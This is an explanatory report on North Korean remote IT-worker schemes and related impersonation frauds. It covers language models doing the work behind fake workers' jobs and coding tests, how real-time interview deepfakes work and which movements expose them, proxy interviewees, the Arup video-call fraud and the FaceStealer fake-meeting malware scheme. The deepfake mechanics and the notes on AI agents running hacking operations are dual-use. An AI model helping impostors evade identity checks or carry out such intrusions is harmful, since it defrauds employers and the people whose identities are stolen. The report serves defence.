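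AI image tools handled one step of this production line. The rest relied on conventional automation and forged documents from a criminal supplier. AI makes personas cheaper and better written, but GitLab's other cases suggest that a determined worker could manage without it. One man ran at least 21 personas from 2021 to 2025, all based on real people in five countries. For five of his eight American identities, he used Photoshop to put his own picture on stolen documents.

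A persona doesn't have to be very good, either. The other worker in Okta's 2026 study, EM, had taken the identity of a man who had posted a photograph online of himself holding his identity document. EM's record of published code seemed to go back to 2011, but EM had created the account's earliest project in December 2024 and falsified the dates. EM's profile pictures, probably AI-generated, didn't look like each other or like the face on the forged document. EM still did hundreds of interviews, had an unusually high success rate in first rounds, and got at least one job. Okta is sure about the job because the new employer welcomed EM in a LinkedIn post illustrated with another AI-generated portrait.

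### What simulated competence is

A convincing persona can get a worker an interview, but the job still requires writing code. In its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), the AI developer Anthropic reported that some North Korean workers were relying on its model Claude to do this, and described their technical competence as "simulated rather than possessed". Simulated competence is skill that a worker appears to have but that a language model supplies.

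Anthropic found the accounts through public reporting on the scheme and through information that other organisations shared privately. It refers to "a large number of accounts" without giving a figure, and divides their use of Claude as follows:

| Use | Share of activity |
|---|---|
| Frontend development (the parts of a website or app that users see) | 61% |
| General programming and scripting | 26% |
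| Interview preparation | 10% |
| Backend development (servers and databases) | 3% |

About 80% of the activity was consistent with active employment, so the workers were using Claude mainly to do jobs they already had, including answering colleagues' messages and responding to criticism of their code. They also used it to get new jobs by inventing careers, tailoring CVs and getting help during coding tests.

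Anthropic concludes that the operators seem unable to program, debug code or even write a professional message without Claude, yet they keep jobs at Fortune 500 companies. North Korea used to train its IT workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could send. Anthropic believes that AI has effectively removed this limit, and that each worker can probably now hold a combination of jobs that would have been impossible without it.

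If this is right, groups outside North Korea that wanted to place someone in a technical job would no longer have to find or train a programmer either. They would need a person willing to take the job and a subscription to an AI service.

### Whether the workers really lack the skill

Anthropic could see what its users asked Claude to do, but not what they could have done without it. A capable programmer who hands routine work to Claude to save time leaves much the same record as one who can't do the work at all, so the shares in the table are weak evidence of ability. The content of the requests is better evidence, and Anthropic illustrates it with simulated examples. Some, such as a question about what a standard database address means, suggest a weak programmer. Others, such as questions about how to use Outlook or what a smiley means, suggest someone new to Western office life, and a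 good North Korean engineer might have to ask them too.

The way Anthropic found the accounts may also have skewed the sample. Many belonged to people whom investigators had already exposed, and careless or struggling workers are probably easier to expose. Skilled workers who rarely need help would also use Claude less. Anthropic attributes the claim about jobs at Fortune 500 companies to public reporting, and does not show that the people who asked the elementary questions held those jobs.

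Other observers disagree about how good the workers are. Okta calls them "minimally skilled", in line with Anthropic. Microsoft calls them "highly skilled" and says that some victims counted them among their most talented employees. Grimes says they often have strong development skills, especially in backend work, which accounted for 3% of the activity Anthropic saw. That share might be low because workers who are good at backend development don't need Claude for it, or because the workers in Anthropic's sample had mostly frontend jobs. Grimes also says employers dismiss many of them quickly, because they discover the fraud or because the work is poor.

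The most likely explanation is that ability varies a lot among the thousands of people in the programme, and that each company encountered different people. The programme clearly had competent programmers before language models could help them, since a team that freelanced for one American client for eight years must have delivered something useful. AI has probably let North Korea use weaker programmers alongside them.

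There is little sign that AI has lifted the limit on the number of workers, as Anthropic supposes it has. Estimates of the workforce for early 2025 were lower than those from a year before, though they came from different bodies and neither is reliable. GitLab also found the financial records of an eight-person team in Beijing led by Kil-Nam Kang. The team earned $1.64 million between the start of 2022 and September 2025, against a target of $1.88 million. Its best results came in the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and its worst in the third quarter of 2025. Members averaged about $14,000 a quarter, less than half the rate of $10,000 a month that other teams reportedly have to earn. GitLab suggests that employers had become more alert by 2025, which may have reduced the team's earnings by more than AI added. One team can't settle the matter, but if AI had multiplied what each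 worker could earn, these records should show some trace of it.

### What AI companies have reported since

OpenAI has seen similar behaviour on ChatGPT. Its case study *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (February 2025) describes accounts that created false job applicants and false referees to vouch for them. The operators wrote social media posts to recruit people who would host laptops or lend their identities for background checks. After apparently getting jobs, they used ChatGPT to write code, message colleagues and think up excuses for avoiding video calls or working at odd hours.

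In June 2025, OpenAI published a second case study under the same title, in which the operators had begun to generate their CVs automatically. OpenAI distinguished a core group from apparent contractors, some of them possibly in Africa, who used ChatGPT to complete job applications and to ask the core group about their own pay. The operators used AI throughout their process but still appeared to be paying people to apply for jobs. OpenAI could not establish anyone's nationality, though the behaviour matched what others have linked to North Korea, and it could not tell how often the applications succeeded.

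These reports support Anthropic's account of what the workers use AI for, but not its claim that the workers would be helpless without it, because OpenAI makes no such judgement.

The models have also become far more capable since 2025. The workers Anthropic described asked Claude one question at a time, and had to understand enough to ask the next one. As of March 2026, Microsoft had seen attackers experiment with AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves, but had not yet seen them used at scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that AI directly executed or coordinated most of the hacking operations it describes. One political activist with stolen access to AI services attacked several victims in a campaign that would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic chose these cases because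 they were notable, so they aren't typical. But if an agent can break into a network with little supervision, it can also do much of the routine programming for an employee who barely understands the work. It could help that employee steal, too, which would once have required a professional hacker.

Workers who depend on a commercial chatbot risk exposure because the company behind it can read what they ask. OpenAI observes that the operators exposed every step to its investigators by using AI throughout. Anthropic and OpenAI have banned the accounts they found and shared information about them. But a banned worker can open another account or switch to a different model, and anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer leaves no record with an AI company.

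### Whether it would pass an AI developer's hiring tests

Technical employers usually give applicants a programming test, which is a particular problem for AI developers because their own products can do the work. Anthropic and OpenAI have both caught suspected fraudulent applicants using their models on coding tests. Those using OpenAI's models also got answers to interview questions in real time. A take-home test can therefore no longer distinguish a good programmer from someone using a good AI model, and a video interview is not much better if the interviewer can't see the rest of the applicant's screen.

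An AI developer can find out whether AI could pass a hiring test by giving the test to its own best model before applicants take it. If the model passes, the company can set a harder task, but it will have to do so again whenever a better model comes out. It could also forbid AI and watch applicants work, and Okta recommends live coding under observation. But programmers now use AI at work, so a test without it measures something slightly different from the job. A company that allows AI in the test could ask applicants to explain why they accepted one of the model's suggestions and rejected another, in enough detail to make reading an answer from a second screen awkward.

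Simulated competence would probably fail in a research job. Apart from interview preparation, everything in Anthropic's table is ordinary software work, mostly on websites and apps, and none of the evidence involves anyone pretending they could train large models. Research candidates also have to discuss their earlier work with people who know the subject. The field is small enough that these people may also know the candidates' supervisors and co-authors, which makes an invented career hard to sustain.

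But AI developers also use contractors and hire people to build websites and internal tools, and these jobs are much closer to what the workers already do. The workers are interested in the industry too. AI roles were over-represented among JJ's interviews, and EM strongly favoured them. Neither Okta nor Anthropic names an AI developer that hired such a worker, so nobody outside those developers can say how often it has happened.

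An applicant can beat even a very good test by sending somebody else to take it. Okta thinks it likely that the most successful applicants it studied act as "interview brokers", who win jobs and then pass them on to other workers. These proxy interviewees may have all the skills the employer wants. To catch the switch, the employer has to check that the person who passed the interview is the one who turns up to work.

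A weak worker who is hired will often be found out on the job, but it takes time. According to Grimes, an employer may need weeks or months to dismiss a false employee after somebody first becomes suspicious. In that time, a worker who is there for the wages collects a few more pay cheques, but an insider placed to obtain a single document may need only an afternoon to get it.

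## Deepfakes in live job interviews

An applicant with a convincing persona and a chatbot to answer the technical questions still has to appear on camera. The man KnowBe4 hired in 2024 showed his own face, since he had already edited it into his application photograph. Other workers may need to hide theirs. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a North Korean worker may want to interview for the same job twice under different names, or may already be on an FBI wanted poster. A worker may also need to look like the person whose identity they have taken, if that person's photographs are online.

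An applicant can use a real-time deepfake, software that replaces a speaker's face or voice during a live call, or pay someone else to take the interview. There is good evidence that applicants do both. It is much less clear how often the deepfakes succeed, because companies mostly publicise interviews where somebody noticed the fake.

### How a real-time deepfake works

For every frame of video, face-swapping software finds the speaker's face and tracks landmarks on it, such as the corners of the eyes and the outline of the lips and jaw, to work out the head's angle and the facial expression. A neural network then generates the other face with the same pose and expression. Finally, the software blends the new face into the frame by matching the colour and lighting and softening the edge. The speaker's real hair, neck, hands and room usually remain visible.

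Voice software similarly keeps the speaker's words and timing but makes them sound like another person. It can also hide where a speaker comes from. NDTV's *North Korean Agents Using AI Tools To Trick Western Firms* reports that, according to Microsoft, North Korean workers use AI to disguise their accents in online interviews. A person still controls the deepfake and has to know what to say, perhaps with help from a chatbot on a second screen.

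A live deepfake is harder to produce than a recorded one because the software has to work in real time. Somebody making a recorded deepfake can spend hours on a short clip and throw away the failures, but an applicant in a live interview gets one attempt. At 30 frames a second, the software has to deliver a new frame every 33 milliseconds. The overall delay also has to stay short, because people start talking over each other when replies lag by more than a few tenths of a second. Converting the voice takes time too, and if the voice and the face are delayed by different amounts, the lips no longer match the words.

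### What gives one away

The weak points follow from how the software works. A hand in front of the face hides the landmarks, so the software has to estimate their positions and may draw the new face over the fingers or let the real one show through. When the speaker turns sideways, half the landmarks disappear and the network has to produce a profile, though its training pictures may have included few profiles. If the light changes suddenly, the generated face may not change with the rest of the picture, and its edge becomes visible. Poor lighting also makes the real face harder to track. When Unit 42 made its own deepfake in 2025, quick head movements, a passing hand and changes of light produced visible faults, and the hand seemed the most effective test.

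Some interviewers ask candidates to move a hand in front of their face, which can disrupt a deepfake filter. Dawid Moczadło, a co-founder of the software company Vidoc Security Lab, told Fortune (2025) that he made this request after noticing that the shading on a candidate's skin kept changing as he moved. The candidate refused. Another interviewer, quoted in a separate Fortune article, asked a candidate to do the same, and the candidate left the call at once. Neither interviewer saw a filter break, so they based their conclusions on the refusal. A refusal is suspicious, but a candidate whose software could handle the gesture would have no need to refuse.

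By 2026, some deepfakes apparently held up even when the person turned their head or waved a hand. In Asia Today's *'Fake Applicants' with AI-Made Faces* (2026), Professor Echizen of Japan's National Institute of Informatics says that these movements used to expose deepfakes, but that it is now difficult to tell them apart by eye. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, explain why many of the old clues are fading. Newer systems can generate a whole frame at once, which leaves no pasted edge, and can keep a face steady between frames and imitate natural blinking. Video-call software then compresses the picture, which can erase the subtler traces that remain. Some of these improvements may not yet have reached software that runs live on an ordinary computer.

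Deepfakes in real interviews are often much less convincing than the best ones. In September 2026, Japanese television showed a recording of an applicant whose profile described him as a Japanese graduate of a Japanese university. J-CAST News (2026) reports that his voice was smooth but his mouth did not match the words. When the interviewer said it sounded as though an AI was talking, he denied it and referred to himself with an honorific that Japanese speakers use only for other people. These signs were enough to catch him without asking him to make a special gesture.

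A face that breaks up during a video interview is important evidence of a deepfake, but seeing nothing wrong when the candidate waves on request is much less reassuring than it was in 2025.

### Cases from real interviews

Readers can judge the public evidence more easily if they separate what people have observed in actual interviews from what researchers have demonstrated in tests or inferred from other clues.

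The FBI warned about deepfakes in job interviews on 28 June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 390*, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center had received complaints about fake voices and video in online interviews for remote jobs. This is observational evidence, though second-hand.

In a 2025 test, Unit 42 had a researcher with no image manipulation experience and little knowledge of deepfakes try to create one that worked live. The researcher succeeded in 70 minutes, using free tools, pictures of people who don't exist, and a five-year-old computer with a consumer graphics card from late 2020. A much more powerful card and a little more time produced a sharper result. The test shows that almost anyone can make a live deepfake at very little cost. Unit 42 does not describe trying the deepfake on an unsuspecting interviewer, so the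 test doesn't show that it would have got anybody a job.

Unit 42 also discusses a Polish AI company, apparently Vidoc, that interviewed two deepfake candidates and suspected that one person was behind both. The candidate was noticeably more confident in the second technical interview, which would be expected if the same person had already heard the questions.

Pindrop, which sells software for detecting fake voices and video, met a similar applicant, whom it calls "Ivan X". Lundin (2026) recounts in *Addressing the Threat of Fake Job Candidates* that he claimed to be a Russian programmer and applied for a senior engineering job. The recruiter noticed that his expressions and lips did not match his words and that he paused unnaturally before answering an unexpected technical question. Eight days later he applied for the same job under the same name through a different recruiter. Pindrop interviewed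 him again to learn more, and he looked like a different person. He then dropped the call, and when he rejoined, the quality of his face had improved. Pindrop's head of personnel took this as a sign of how quickly such fraudsters improve, but the applicant may have just restarted the software or found a better connection. Pindrop observed the fake directly, though it has an obvious commercial interest in the story.

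Later in 2025, two applicants for senior engineering jobs at a cryptocurrency company used face filters on recorded calls. Hackread's *North Korean Hackers Caught on Video Using AI Filters* reports that one man's mouth stayed shut while he spoke. Both men claimed to be Mexican engineers with degrees from Mexican universities, but neither could speak Spanish. Security analysts traced the men's connections through a service popular with North Korean workers to computers in American laptop farms. The analysts inferred that the men were North Korean.

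*North Korean IT worker infiltrations exploded 220% over the past 12 months* (Gerut, 2025) quotes CrowdStrike's judgement that the workers "very likely" use real-time deepfakes in video interviews. CrowdStrike's investigators had seen workers search for face-swapping applications and pay for deepfake services, which is only indirect evidence that the workers used deepfakes in interviews. CrowdStrike adds that a deepfake would let one operator interview repeatedly for the same position under different personas. Unit 42 had made this point a few months earlier in almost the same words, so the two companies' assessments may not be independent.

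In the best-documented case, a Tokyo IT company interviewed a man in early March 2026. His CV listed Japanese as his native language, but on the call he said he had grown up in the United States, spoke Japanese poorly and wanted to work entirely from abroad. When the interviewer told him the job required coming to the office, he excused himself and left, about two minutes after the call began. The interviewer then looked up the professional profile listed on the CV and found that it belonged to the head of another Tokyo software company, whose education and career matched the application.

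After watching the recording, this executive believed someone had recreated his face from pictures and videos he had posted online. The newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun sent the recording to three organisations, including Okta. All three thought it was probably or possibly a deepfake, and pointed to an unnatural hairline, eyes that briefly slipped out of place and a mismatch between mouth and voice. The evidence of a link to North Korea is weaker. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1421* says the case may fit the workers' methods, but that the reporting does not definitively attribute it to the North Korean government.

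| Evidence | Grade | Link to North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| FBI warning, 2022 | Observed, at second hand through complaints | None stated |
| Unit 42's novice, 2025 | Demonstrated in a test | Not applicable |
| Polish AI company, 2025 | Observed by interviewers | Inferred from similar methods |
| "Ivan X" at Pindrop | Observed by recruiters | Not established |
| Cryptocurrency company, 2025 | Observed on two recordings | Inferred from network connections |
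| CrowdStrike's report, 2025 | Inferred, "very likely" | CrowdStrike's own attribution |
| Tokyo, 2026 | Observed on a recording, supported by three outside analyses | Suspected |

None of the deepfaked applicants in these interviews got the job. That is partly why the cases are known, since employers can't report fakes they never notice. The cases show that applicants use live deepfakes, but they probably make the technique look clumsier than it is and give little idea of how common it is. Asia Today mentions Okta's interview count alongside the Tokyo case, but that count covers suspected North Korean workers whether or not they used a false face.

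### How well people and software detect them

People miss many deepfakes even when they are looking for them. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake—And Neither Can Your Brain Nor Eyes* (Arisoy, Huq and colleagues, 2026), participants watched real videos, deepfakes and videos of genuine look-alikes, and judged which were authentic. They accepted 26.68% of the manipulated clips as real. For well-known public figures the share rose to 31.94%, so knowing the face did not help them. They were much better at identifying human look-alikes, with 95.24% accuracy.

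The researchers also recorded participants' brain activity and eye movements to see whether viewers react to a fake without being aware of it. Neither measure differed significantly between real and deepfake videos. This counts against the idea that interviewers could learn to spot deepfakes by trusting an uneasy feeling.

These clips were silent recordings, and the participants could take as long as they liked. An interviewer on a live call can also hear the candidate and ask questions, and the software has to generate the fake in real time, which may make it easier to spot. But an interviewer is also busy assessing the candidate and usually isn't expecting a fake. The study didn't measure which of these effects is stronger, so its miss rate of about a quarter is only a rough guide to job interviews. Even experience with deepfakes may not help much. ThaiCERT's *AI Security Startup CEO Shares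 Near-Miss With Deepfake Job Applicant* (2026) describes how a suspected North Korean applicant nearly fooled Jason Rebholz, who runs an AI security company and had spent years studying deepfakes.

Software can examine details that people overlook. Biometric Update describes a staged Zoom interview in which the detection company Reality Defender created a false candidate called Gary. He passed every check that relied on sight or hearing, but the company's software flagged him within seconds. One success against the company's own fake is little evidence of how well the software would detect other fakes, or how often it would flag honest applicants. Ho and colleagues note that detectors with excellent scores on standard test collections do substantially worse on new generators and real-world footage.

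False alarms matter because most applicants are honest. Ho and colleagues illustrate this with 100,000 hypothetical interactions and a defence that stops 90% of attacks.

| Share that are attacks | Honest interactions left undisturbed | Attacks stopped | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 90 | 100 | 47.4% |
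| 0.01% | 99% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

How useful this defence is depends heavily on how common attacks are. Interviews for remote programming jobs probably attract more of them than ordinary video calls do. Remote Work Privacy Insights cites a survey of 3,000 job seekers by the research firm Gartner, in which 6% admitted to interview fraud, either posing as someone else or having someone pose as them. If 6% of interviews were attacks, about 85% of the alarms in this example would be genuine. But the survey also counts impostors who didn't use deepfakes, and it measures how many people have ever cheated, not how many interviews involve cheating.

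An employer that doesn't know the true rate shouldn't reject people because a detector flagged them. It can still respond to a flag by verifying the applicant's identity in another way, which takes an honest person a few minutes.

### Stopping the hire as well as the fake

Ho and colleagues argue that even a perfect detector might not prevent the harm. The warning might come too late, or the person on the call might ignore it or have no way to verify who they were talking to. Tests of a defence should therefore follow the whole interaction and count how often the harmful action does not happen. They should also count how many honest interactions go ahead undisturbed, since a system that challenged everybody would stop many attacks but make video calls unusable. Tests should include a comparison group with no defence, because some attacks fail on their own. The proposal is conceptual, and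 Ho and colleagues have not yet tested whether it improves protection.

In the Tokyo interview, for example, the applicant left because he would have had to appear in person. The outside analysts judged the recording only after he had gone, so detection played no part in the outcome.

The case supports their distinction better than it supports any particular defence. The attendance rule was a condition of the job, and an honest applicant who wanted to work from abroad would also have withdrawn. The rule also protected only one employer. When the executive asked about the case on social media, many people replied that someone using his name had applied to their companies too.

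Detecting a deepfake is also more likely to prevent harm in hiring than in general. Someone being pressed by a fake executive to transfer money may have only minutes to decide, but an employer usually has days or weeks between an interview and the first day of work. In that time it can have a recording analysed, call the applicant back or ask for a meeting, so a warning that arrives the next morning is still useful. A confirmed deepfake should also be enough to reject the applicant, because an honest applicant has little reason to use another person's face.

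A more serious limitation of deepfake detection is that some false applicants don't use deepfakes. Even a perfect detector would have cleared the man who passed four interviews at KnowBe4, and it would clear any applicant who paid a real person to appear instead.

### Paying somebody else to appear

*Code Names, Fake Personas, and Iranian Recruits* (2026), by the security company Flare, is the most detailed account of how North Korea uses proxies to sit interviews on its workers' behalf. Flare obtained weekly reports and browser data from computers that it believes the workers used. One operator, code-named Sea, ran the LinkedIn profile of "Jack Long", an invented American programmer. Sea hired an Iranian developer called Hasan, rewrote Jack Long's CV to fit Hasan's skills, and applied for more than 100 jobs a day in Jack Long's name. Hasan answered when employers called. If a proxy failed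 an interview, an operator reviewed the recording and gave feedback.

Flare counted at least 14 named Iranian recruits at various stages of the process, and at least two Iranians who received formal offers from US employers. A 2024 offer letter promised one recruit $500 a month for part-time work as an "Interview Associate", rising to $2,700 after the recruit won a job. Another pitch offered $1,500 a month just to attend company meetings while the North Koreans wrote the code. One job the network won paid $125,000 a year, or about $10,400 a month. The "Interview Associate" pay was about 5% of that salary at the starting rate and about a quarter at the higher rate.

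In September 2026 NBC News described proxies as North Korea's way of getting round tighter identity checks. Hong (2026), summarising the report for the South Korean news site iNews24, writes that some companies now ask candidates to make movements that would expose an AI filter, or to criticise Kim Jong Un. An Iranian proxy who uses no filter and doesn't fear Pyongyang can do both. Some proxies also take tests or meet the employer in person. NBC's figures for Iranian recruits and offers come from Flare, so they aren't independent evidence for Flare's findings.

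Companies' checks may have made proxies more attractive to North Korea by making deepfakes less useful, but the timing suggests that they can't fully explain the turn to real people that NBC describes. The operators in Flare's documents were already looking for Iranian developers by May 2024. Unit 42 published its advice on hand and head movements in 2025, and the FBI recommended asking applicants for simple movements that July.

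The operators also seem to have recruited people, rather than relying on face filters, because they needed good English speakers. They turned down recruits whose English wasn't good enough, and one searched the web to find out whether Iranians or Lebanese speak it better. *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) follows a new member of a North Korean cell, known as Jasmine, who had no technical skills and had never done an interview. The cell wanted her for her spoken English, and within days it had arranged for her to meet a client's chief executive. A face filter would not have met that need. Software can now improve an accent and suggest answers, but someone still has to hold a natural conversation.

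Applicants can also combine a deepfake with a proxy. An executive at Glider, which makes interview software, told the trade publication HR Brew, in an article that Fortune carried, that deepfake candidates were becoming more common partly because job seekers hire professional interviewers. The deepfake gives the proxy the applicant's face during the interview, so colleagues don't see a different face on screen when the applicant starts work.

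The spread of proxies is therefore only weak evidence that deepfakes are failing, and deepfakes were still turning up in interviews in September 2026. The spread is much better evidence that skilled people in sanctioned countries are cheap to hire compared with an American salary. Deepfake software costs even less, but the saving is small, and a person brings fluent speech, programming ability and a face that passes any gesture test.

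Using people creates problems that using software doesn't. One of the Iranian recruits complained about the pay, and several said that military service was an obstacle. Each recruit also knows something about the scheme and can reveal it. McKenzie got invitations to the private chat groups of Jasmine's cell by winning its members' trust, without breaking into any system.

A single in-person meeting would stop an applicant who depends on a deepfake, but not a proxy who can travel. The Tokyo company wanted its new employee in the office regularly, so a proxy would have had to keep coming to work.

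## Impersonating someone the company already trusts

Someone who phones a company pretending to be its finance chief relies on the trust employees already have in that person, and only has to be convincing until the listener does what the caller wants. North Korea's false job applicants have to win a company's trust and then keep it while doing the job. News reports often discuss the two together because both can involve a fake face on a video call.

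An impersonator borrows the authority of someone the company already trusts, while a placed insider has to get hired and then work alongside colleagues until they come to rely on them. Impersonation is much quicker and may carry far more authority than any new employee has, but it works only until someone checks with the real person. The same check doesn't expose a placed insider, because the employee the company would contact is the insider.

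An impersonator has to resemble someone the target may have worked with for years, whereas a fake applicant's face usually only has to match a photograph the applicant supplied. Senior executives are easier to imitate than most people because they give talks and interviews that anyone can download.

### The Arup fraud

The best-known case took place at Arup, a British engineering firm. In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction that had to be carried out. The message appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. Kong, in *‘Everyone looked real’*, describes it as an apparent phishing message, meaning one that tricks its reader into giving something away.

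The sender invited the employee to a supposedly encrypted meeting. According to The Standard's *200m lost following CFO's order in meeting*, four to six other people were due to attend, and the employee recognised some of those on screen as finance staff from headquarters. After the employee gave a short self-introduction, the "finance chief" spent most of the meeting giving investment instructions and ended it abruptly.

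Further instructions arrived by instant message. Within a week the employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to five local bank accounts. The fraud came to light about a week later, when the employee contacted the UK headquarters. Police received a report on 29 January and publicised the case in early February without naming the company. Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim, as South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam* reports.

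The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* says that, besides holding the meeting, the fraudsters contacted other Hong Kong staff by WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video call, which made their story more believable. A police inspector said fraudsters like to pose as bosses because subordinates tend not to interrupt them. A fraudster posing as an executive can also claim to be busy and leave before anyone asks a question.

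An Arup spokesman said in May 2024 that "none of our internal systems were compromised". In the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025), the firm's chief information officer said that the fraud had affected no data and called it "technology-enhanced social engineering" (social engineering means manipulating people instead of machines). These are the company's own statements, but they fit what the police described. The fraudsters didn't need access to Arup's systems, because an employee who already had it made the payments for them.

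### Whether the faces were live

People often cite the Arup fraud as proof that criminals can use deepfakes in live conversation. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (Xavier, 2025), for example, describes it as perhaps the first known use of several deepfakes in "a live business meeting". The paper also calls the victim a bank manager.

The Hong Kong police concluded instead that the deepfakes were made in advance. In Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024), a senior officer says that the fraudsters made them from video and audio of their targets taken from YouTube, and that the videos involved no dialogue with the victim. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, also says that the meeting was prerecorded and that "there was actually no interaction" between the employee and the fraudster.

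The police inferred from their investigation that the fraudsters played a video made in advance, but they have not published a recording. The inference fits what happened in the meeting. Fraudsters playing a video would have wanted the target to say little, and they would have wanted to leave quickly and switch to text messages, all of which happened. With a working real-time deepfake, they could have answered questions and stayed on the call until the transfers were made. The one-to-one video calls to other staff leave a little doubt, but none of the police accounts describes a fake executive holding a conversation.

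After the fraud, Arup's chief information officer tried to make a real-time deepfake of himself. It took him about 45 minutes with free software, although he said the result "wasn't particularly convincing". In a similar Unit 42 test, a novice needed 70 minutes. His experiment suggests that the fraudsters could have used live tools, but not that they did, and he may have unintentionally added to the confusion on that point.

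The Arup fraud used a recording, which can't answer questions, so the employee could have exposed it by asking one. Because job interviews consist almost entirely of questions, the case provides almost no evidence about whether a deepfaked applicant could pass an interview.

The same trick worked again in May 2024, when someone posing as the UK finance chief of a multinational trading company held a video meeting of nearly 30 minutes with an employee and told them to transfer nearly HK$4 million. Police believed the fraudster had again played altered versions of public videos.

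Such cases were rare, or at least rarely reported. The legislator's question cited a study that found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2024. The police, who had kept separate figures since 2023, knew of three deepfake frauds in total, and only the Arup case fell in that quarter. In the third, a gang used face-swapping software to apply for loans under stolen identities. The police figure is surely too low, because victims may not notice a deepfake or may prefer to keep quiet about it. But the tenfold rise is not much of a guide either, because its base was not stated.

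### Cloned voices

Xavier recounts that in 2019 a caller who sounded like a German chief executive persuaded a subordinate at a British subsidiary to transfer €220,000. Many people regard this as the first voice-cloning fraud, but the claim that software produced the voice came from the company's insurer, and no published recording supports it.

Voice-cloning software learns the tone, accent and rhythm of a person's speech from a sample and speaks new words in that voice. Some commercial tools need only a few seconds of audio. Xavier summarises a 2024 experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. They mistook a cloned voice for the original speaker's about 80% of the time.

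These results make voice cloning a plausible explanation for many frauds, but a victim's account can't confirm it. If listeners can't tell a clone from the real person, a victim who says the caller sounded exactly like the boss is probably describing the impression truthfully but can't know what produced it. A good human mimic or a bad phone line might have the same effect. To establish that a caller used AI, investigators need a recording they can analyse, or the fraudster's computer or messages.

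In a much larger case, American prosecutors say they can prove that three men used AI to impersonate company executives. In November 2026 the prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit, whom police in Spain and the UK had arrested over the previous months. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) reports that the men and their associates allegedly took more than $129 million from companies between July 2024 and February 2026. The six losses it lists range from $2.7 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company.

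According to the indictment, a caller who used AI to mimic the chief executive's voice or image asked an employee to help with a confidential transaction. The caller then referred the employee to people posing as lawyers at a large international firm, who helped make the transaction look real. Greig (2026), in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*, adds that Soall usually played the lawyers and worked from a script.

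If the allegation is true, bringing in the lawyers was a clever way to limit how long the callers had to imitate the chief executive, whose voice the employee might know well. The longer discussion of the payment could then take place with a lawyer whom the employee had probably never met, and who didn't have to sound like anyone in particular. The arrangement suggests that the callers talked with their victims, which would make this better evidence of live AI impersonation than the Arup case. The men are awaiting extradition, and the allegations have not been tested in court.

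Not every large fraud of this kind comes with such a claim. IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (2026) describes a WhatsApp call from a fake chairman that led a chief executive to authorise a transfer of $36.3 million, more than Arup lost, for an acquisition that didn't exist. The call alone isn't evidence of a cloned voice, because people impersonated executives by phone and email long before software could help them.

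### FaceStealer

In a scheme the FBI calls FaceStealer, North Korean state hackers use impersonation to get into the target's computer, rather than to obtain a bank transfer as in the frauds described so far. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026), a warning from 12 November, says they stole more than $400 million in cryptocurrency this way in 18 months. Most of the targets worked in the cryptocurrency industry. Others maintained open-source software, which many companies build into their own products.

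Each theft makes the next one easier:

1. The hackers begin with a victim whose computer they already control. They take over the victim's account on Telegram or a similar service, and they have webcam footage that they secretly recorded while the victim waited for a video call to start.
2. They write to the victim's contacts from the real account and suggest a call, perhaps to catch up or to discuss an investment. They can read the old chats, so they know what the two people usually talk about.
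3. The contact receives a meeting link that leads to a copy of Zoom or Microsoft Teams on the hackers' own server.
4. In the fake meeting, the contact sees footage of the person they know. The hackers often play videos of other people too, so that it looks like a group call.
5. A message in the victim's name says that the others can't hear the contact properly and explains how to fix the problem. The "fix" installs malicious software.
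6. The fake meeting has been recording the contact's webcam as well, and the hackers can use the footage to deceive the contact's own friends and colleagues.

The FBI seized more than 900 videos of victims and says that the scheme "continues to overwhelmingly rely" on genuine recordings. But the hackers have begun to make deepfakes from public pictures of well-known people in the industry, and they sometimes mix these with real footage in the same meeting. The full headline of The Hacker News' *FBI Says North Korean Hackers Stole Over $400 Million in Crypto* (2026) attributes the thefts to "Deepfake Video Calls", which gives AI a much larger role than the FBI does.

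The main trick in both FaceStealer and the Arup fraud is to show the target a familiar face that can't hold a conversation, and to arrange the meeting so that this doesn't seem strange. The excuse at Arup was that the boss was too busy for questions, and in FaceStealer it is that the sound is broken. Deepfakes mainly let hackers impersonate more people, because they no longer need to break into someone's computer first.

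Checking with the real person is also harder here than it was at Arup. If a suspicious contact replies on Telegram to ask "is this really you?", the question goes to the hackers. The contact has to use another channel, such as a phone number they already had, and most people wouldn't think to do that when a friend writes from the usual account.

In several cases, the hackers then waited months, and sometimes over a year, for the balance in a cryptocurrency wallet to grow before they emptied it. An impersonation that takes minutes can therefore give them access for as long as many jobs last. If the victim's computer connects to an employer's network, the hackers may also be able to use that connection.

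### How one deceived developer affected OpenAI

The FBI also describes how, earlier in 2026, the hackers lured the maintainer of a significant open-source JavaScript library into a fake Teams meeting that seemed to include at least one person the maintainer recognised. The FBI is likely describing the attack on Axios, a library that programs use to exchange data over the web, because the timing, target and culprit match. On 31 March, hackers who had taken over a developer's account published two infected updates to the library, according to *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), from the unrelated news site Axios. CPO Magazine's *Axios Supply Chain Attack Hits OpenAI* says that Microsoft attributes the attack to a North Korean group it calls Sapphire Sleet, one of the names the FBI gives for the group behind FaceStealer.

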